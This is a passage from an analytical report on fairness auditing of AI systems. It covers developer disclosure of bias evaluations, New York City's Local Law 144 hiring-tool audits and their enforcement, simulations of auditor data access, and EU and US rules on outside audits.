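*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so a fixed rule such as the four-fifths rule does not suit it. This is a reasonable argument against demanding a single fairness score. The paper instead recommends that developers disclose more about their systems and test them with varied inputs and design choices, so that others can judge fairness in a particular setting. For example, a bank choosing a telephone assistant could use results broken down by accent or language, but would learn little from a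 small change in a pooled score.

### How much detail developers publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers' reporting with outsiders'. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored each source from 0 to 3 for its detail on each of seven topics, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental impact. A source got 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation, and 3 if it explained the method well enough for readers to understand the result.

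The average was 0.77 for first-party reporting and 2.64 for third-party reporting. The paper's tables imply a similar first-party average, about 0.78, when results that developers released later are included, but only about 0.56 for the 186 release reports alone. The later results average about 2, which fits the researchers' observation that such reports tend to be more thorough, but they are less useful to customers who have already chosen a model.

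The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how vague developers are. A release report scored zero on every topic it left out, while third-party sources appear to have been scored only on the topics they covered. The researchers also required the third-party papers they found to be peer-reviewed, but accepted developers' blog posts and press releases.

The published tables allow a fairer comparison, limited to release reports that included some evaluation of a topic.

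| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation | Average detail, all 186 | Average detail, excluding those with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 121 (65%) | 0.72 | 2.0 |

The third-party averages for these topics must be at least 2.8 and 2.9, so outsiders still gave more detail. But most of the difference comes from the two-thirds of release reports that had nothing on the topic.

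Developers' reporting on bias has also become less detailed. The quarterly results give these yearly averages:

| Year | Release reports | Average detail on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 |

A change in which companies released models could explain some of the decline. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta described bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The average for all developers rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although only 11 models came out that quarter. The data end there, so they do not show whether the recovery lasted.

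The researchers interviewed ten people about the reasons, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay", and added that companies often run such tests only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. An academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that suitable tests don't exist, and someone at a non-profit mentioned a lack of staff. The researchers found these people through their own contacts, so the interviews suggest motives but don't show how common they are.

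The scores measure how much detail a source reports, not the quality of the test. A well-documented test with badly matched prompts could score 3, while a careful private audit would score 0. A company with a low score may still have looked for bias, but it gave customers and researchers little to check.

### What a developer's own audit can settle

Outside tests have raised some questions that only a developer can answer, unless it shares its data. Examples include how often Amazon's customers leave out the verb that Rufus needs, and whether models search the web less often for Spanish questions about voting. OpenAI can measure how Memory affects the advice that different users receive, and find which stage of training widens or narrows a gap.

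Developers can also fix a fault and test the product again. Anthropic largely corrected weaknesses in its June models' replies about suicide and self-harm by changing the instructions on claude.ai. OpenAI added internal tests for stereotypes after its study of names. An outsider can confirm that a product's answers have improved, but usually can't tell whether the company fixed the cause or changed only the cases in the published test.

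A developer's own audit cannot assure the public that the company chose the right groups and measures, or that it published its unfavorable results. A higher HealthBench score, for example, does not show whether patients with limited English get safe advice. Even an honest company has to decide what counts as a harmful stereotype and how large a gap is acceptable, and the people affected may disagree.

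A developer's logs also leave out some of the people it most needs to study. Someone who gives up after several bad answers sends no more messages, so a group the chatbot serves badly may make up a shrinking share of the data. To find out why people left or never signed up, the company would have to contact them.

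## Laws and access rules for outside auditors

A company that tests its own product can decide not to look for disparities, or not to publish those it finds. A law can change this by requiring companies to commission audits or by giving outsiders a right to data. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires audits, and the European Union has adopted some rules of both kinds.

### What New York's law requires

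Employers in New York City may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The requirements come from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and from rules and guidance the city added in 2023. The employer or employment agency, not the vendor, must ensure that the audit takes place. The vendor may still hire the auditor and coordinate data collection so that one audit serves many customers.

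The rules disqualify any auditor who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, and the company that commissions the audit can pay for it.

For a tool that recommends or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median score for all applicants. The law does not require results by age or disability.

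The required calculation compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss a disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

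The data should come from real use of the tool and may combine records from several employers, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on an audit of combined records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

An auditor may use test data after deciding that there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city has not defined. Records can be too few because the tool is new or because the employer does not ask applicants about race and sex. The city does not allow auditors to guess those traits, and it sets no standard for test data. The published summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

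The employer must post that summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also give the date it started using the tool. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still report the group's size and rate.

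No audit result makes a tool unlawful under New York City's Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the city's example audits, the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, based on 12 people.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began in July 2023. They found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about a tool.

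The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a writing test 30 per cent each, has to commission an audit. If the score and the interview each count for 40 per cent, it does not. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot count those that violate the law because they cannot see these weights.

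An employer with a poor result also has a reason to keep it private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look better than they are.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits came from 44 reports and covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

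| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that used records of real use | 75% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |
| Reports whose type of data was unclear | 9% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits that did not identify the job | 62% |

Some reports used scores from a random number generator as test data, so their results don't measure how the tool treats people. Some employers that used HireVue's tools posted results that appeared to come from the same analyses. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

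The 53 per cent figure can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, which found that about 96 per cent of impact ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 4 per cent of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 70 per cent of reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups, especially since the law does not require a significance test. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

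Missing demographic data could change many of the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to one group:

lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In another of the city's examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and the traits of another 250 applicants were unknown. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate could be from 170/640 (27 per cent) to 420/640 (66 per cent), depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones.

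Some employers stopped using hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaced the tools, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems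 in the same audits.

All 32 companies had published something, so neither count includes employers that used a tool and posted nothing. The department could have found those employers only by investigating without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints or to study why it received so few complaints, saying it had no evidence of widespread violations and citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

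Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But the consumer protection section of its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes new rules on hidden fees and subscriptions but no change to the bias-audit rules.

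### An independent auditor with the vendor's data

The law requires the auditor to be independent but lets the vendor control much of the test. A vendor that arranges an audit can collect the records, merge them across customers and jobs, and give the auditor the merged file. The auditor might then calculate every ratio correctly without learning that one employer's tool rejected most Black applicants. Combined figures hid disparities this way at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators calculate ratios for each position.

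The city asks auditors to explain any limit on the period or region the records cover, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. *Null Compliance* adds that hired auditors usually cannot examine the vendor's underlying system or training data. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

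### How much data an auditor needs

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in *Access Denied* to measure how limits on data affect the results. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia for a model predicting who would reoffend within three years, and records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers for a model predicting who had public health insurance. In each case, they kept 30 per cent of the records for the audit and compared racial groups.

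For parole, the researchers measured the difference in how often the model predicted reoffending for Black and white people. For insurance, they averaged the gaps in true and false positive rates. They gave the auditor one of three levels of access.

| Level of access | What the auditor received |
|---|---|
| Totals | The number of right and wrong predictions of each kind for each group |
| Records with predictions | Each person's data, group and true outcome, and the model's prediction or a way to obtain it |
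| Records without predictions | The same data with no access to the model, so the auditor had to train a copy from a description of its design |

Totals gave accurate estimates even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. The estimates became unreliable only when the noise was very strong or the sample was smaller than about 5,000 people. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used totals to compare the sexes in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in a legal case. But an auditor with only totals can't examine a group that the company did not count separately, or look for the cause of a gap.

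Results from individual records depended on the quality of the records. The next table shows the average share of estimates that fell within the 95 per cent range from an audit with complete data, except for synthetic data, where it shows the highest share.

| Problem with the data | Records with predictions | Records without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent of the records removed | 68% | 68% |
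| 1 per cent of important values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Synthetic data in place of real records | 7% or less | 8% or less |

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the original records, did worst because the programs tended to erase the difference between groups. Data from one program suggested equal treatment however large the true gap was. A company that gave an auditor such data to protect privacy could hide a disparity without meaning to.

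Missing facts could also mislead an auditor who had to run the model on incomplete records. The estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed two or three minor facts from the insurance data, or five to seven from the parole data. Missing facts made large disparities look smaller.

An estimate can fall outside the range without being seriously wrong. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors with reasonably large and complete samples were very unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion. The risk was higher with small samples. When the true gap was seven percentage points, 25 per cent of samples of 500 and more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 pointed to the wrong group. The usual formula for one random sample gives only about 5 and 1 per cent, so the simulation probably includes variation from retraining the model and resampling the records.

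Training a copy worked about as well as having the real predictions if the audit sample was the same size, but it required more data overall. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160 per cent more data. The auditor also had to know what type of model the company used and its main settings, which companies seldom reveal. The researchers created their cases of large disparity by reassigning people between racial groups, so real disparities might be harder or easier to detect.

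### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment and other employment decisions as high-risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that a provider must assess such a system before selling it and after any substantial change, and monitor it once it is in use. This monitoring could catch a change between testing and use like the one in Amsterdam. But Article 43 lets providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, so the Act does not guarantee a third-party audit.

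The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools and other listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders stronger rights but covers different companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, cooperate with the auditor and publish the results. They may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, compared with $1,500 a day in New York.

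Approved researchers can also request data from these platforms, including performance figures, training data and source code. A platform cannot refuse on the basis of commercial interest alone and must justify any refusal. The detailed procedure for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. These rights would not have helped the researchers who studied pymetrics, because it is not a large platform. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider similar access to hiring systems, because few vendors will offer it voluntarily.

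Privacy rules could weaken this access. Platforms should anonymize personal data or replace names with codes unless that would make the research impossible. Some legal scholars suggest synthetic data as one solution. Zaccour and colleagues note this proposal, but their own results are evidence against it.

### The United States

The US government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. A 2025 executive order told agencies to review cases that relied on disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department issued a rule ending such liability for organizations that receive federal funding, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. New York State has moved in the opposite direction by amending its human rights law, which may lead to more claims. Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment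 decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Private lawsuits therefore matter more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants say that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to bring age claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. An audit under Local Law 144 would not test the age claim because such audits cover only race and sex.

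*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, over whether a vendor's scores count as consumer reports, as credit reports do. If they do, applicants could demand to see and correct the information behind the scores. A lawsuit can also force a vendor to hand over records it would not give a researcher, though a court may keep them confidential.

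### What vendors object to

Privacy is a serious objection to outside audits, because measuring disparities requires some of the most sensitive facts about people. For a first check, totals with random noise added are usually enough. For closer study, auditors could work on real records inside a secure system and take away only the results. UK regulators have proposed a version of this in which companies place their algorithms in a protected environment for outsiders to test. Secure access also partly addresses the concern that an audit could expose a company to hackers.

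Companies also say that auditors would learn trade secrets, or that people who knew how a system worked could game it. Government bodies can be just as reluctant. The Dutch government, for example, refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should at least be able to send a system questions they choose and see its outputs. This access does not reveal the code, and it costs less than a full inspection because auditors can reuse the same test on different products. But it can't show why a system fails or how carefully the company built it, and a developer can make a system behave differently for an auditor it recognizes.

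Another objection is that outside tests are unreliable. Epic and OpenAI said that researchers had tested their products in unsuitable ways, and some of their criticisms had merit. Zaccour and colleagues reply that poor access causes many of these disputes, including the one over COMPAS. Better data would help with factual disagreements, such as which version of a product the researchers tested, but it would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, which was over how to measure fairness.

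A contract can give the company a chance to correct such errors without letting it suppress the results, as the pymetrics agreement did.

Employers also worry that a published audit could become legal evidence against them. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered protection to employers that publish audits under a local law. Such protection might encourage more of them to publish. But if it also shielded them from liability for the disparity itself, an employer could report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

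Researchers who test a product without permission may face lawsuits or pressure from the company to stop. The research group AlgorithmWatch abandoned a study of Instagram under pressure from Meta. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court found that researchers would not commit a crime under the main computer-hacking law by creating false accounts on job sites to look for discrimination, but a company could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. A law could protect good-faith testers from such lawsuits if they collected as little personal data as possible, avoided disrupting the service and told the company about serious faults before publishing.
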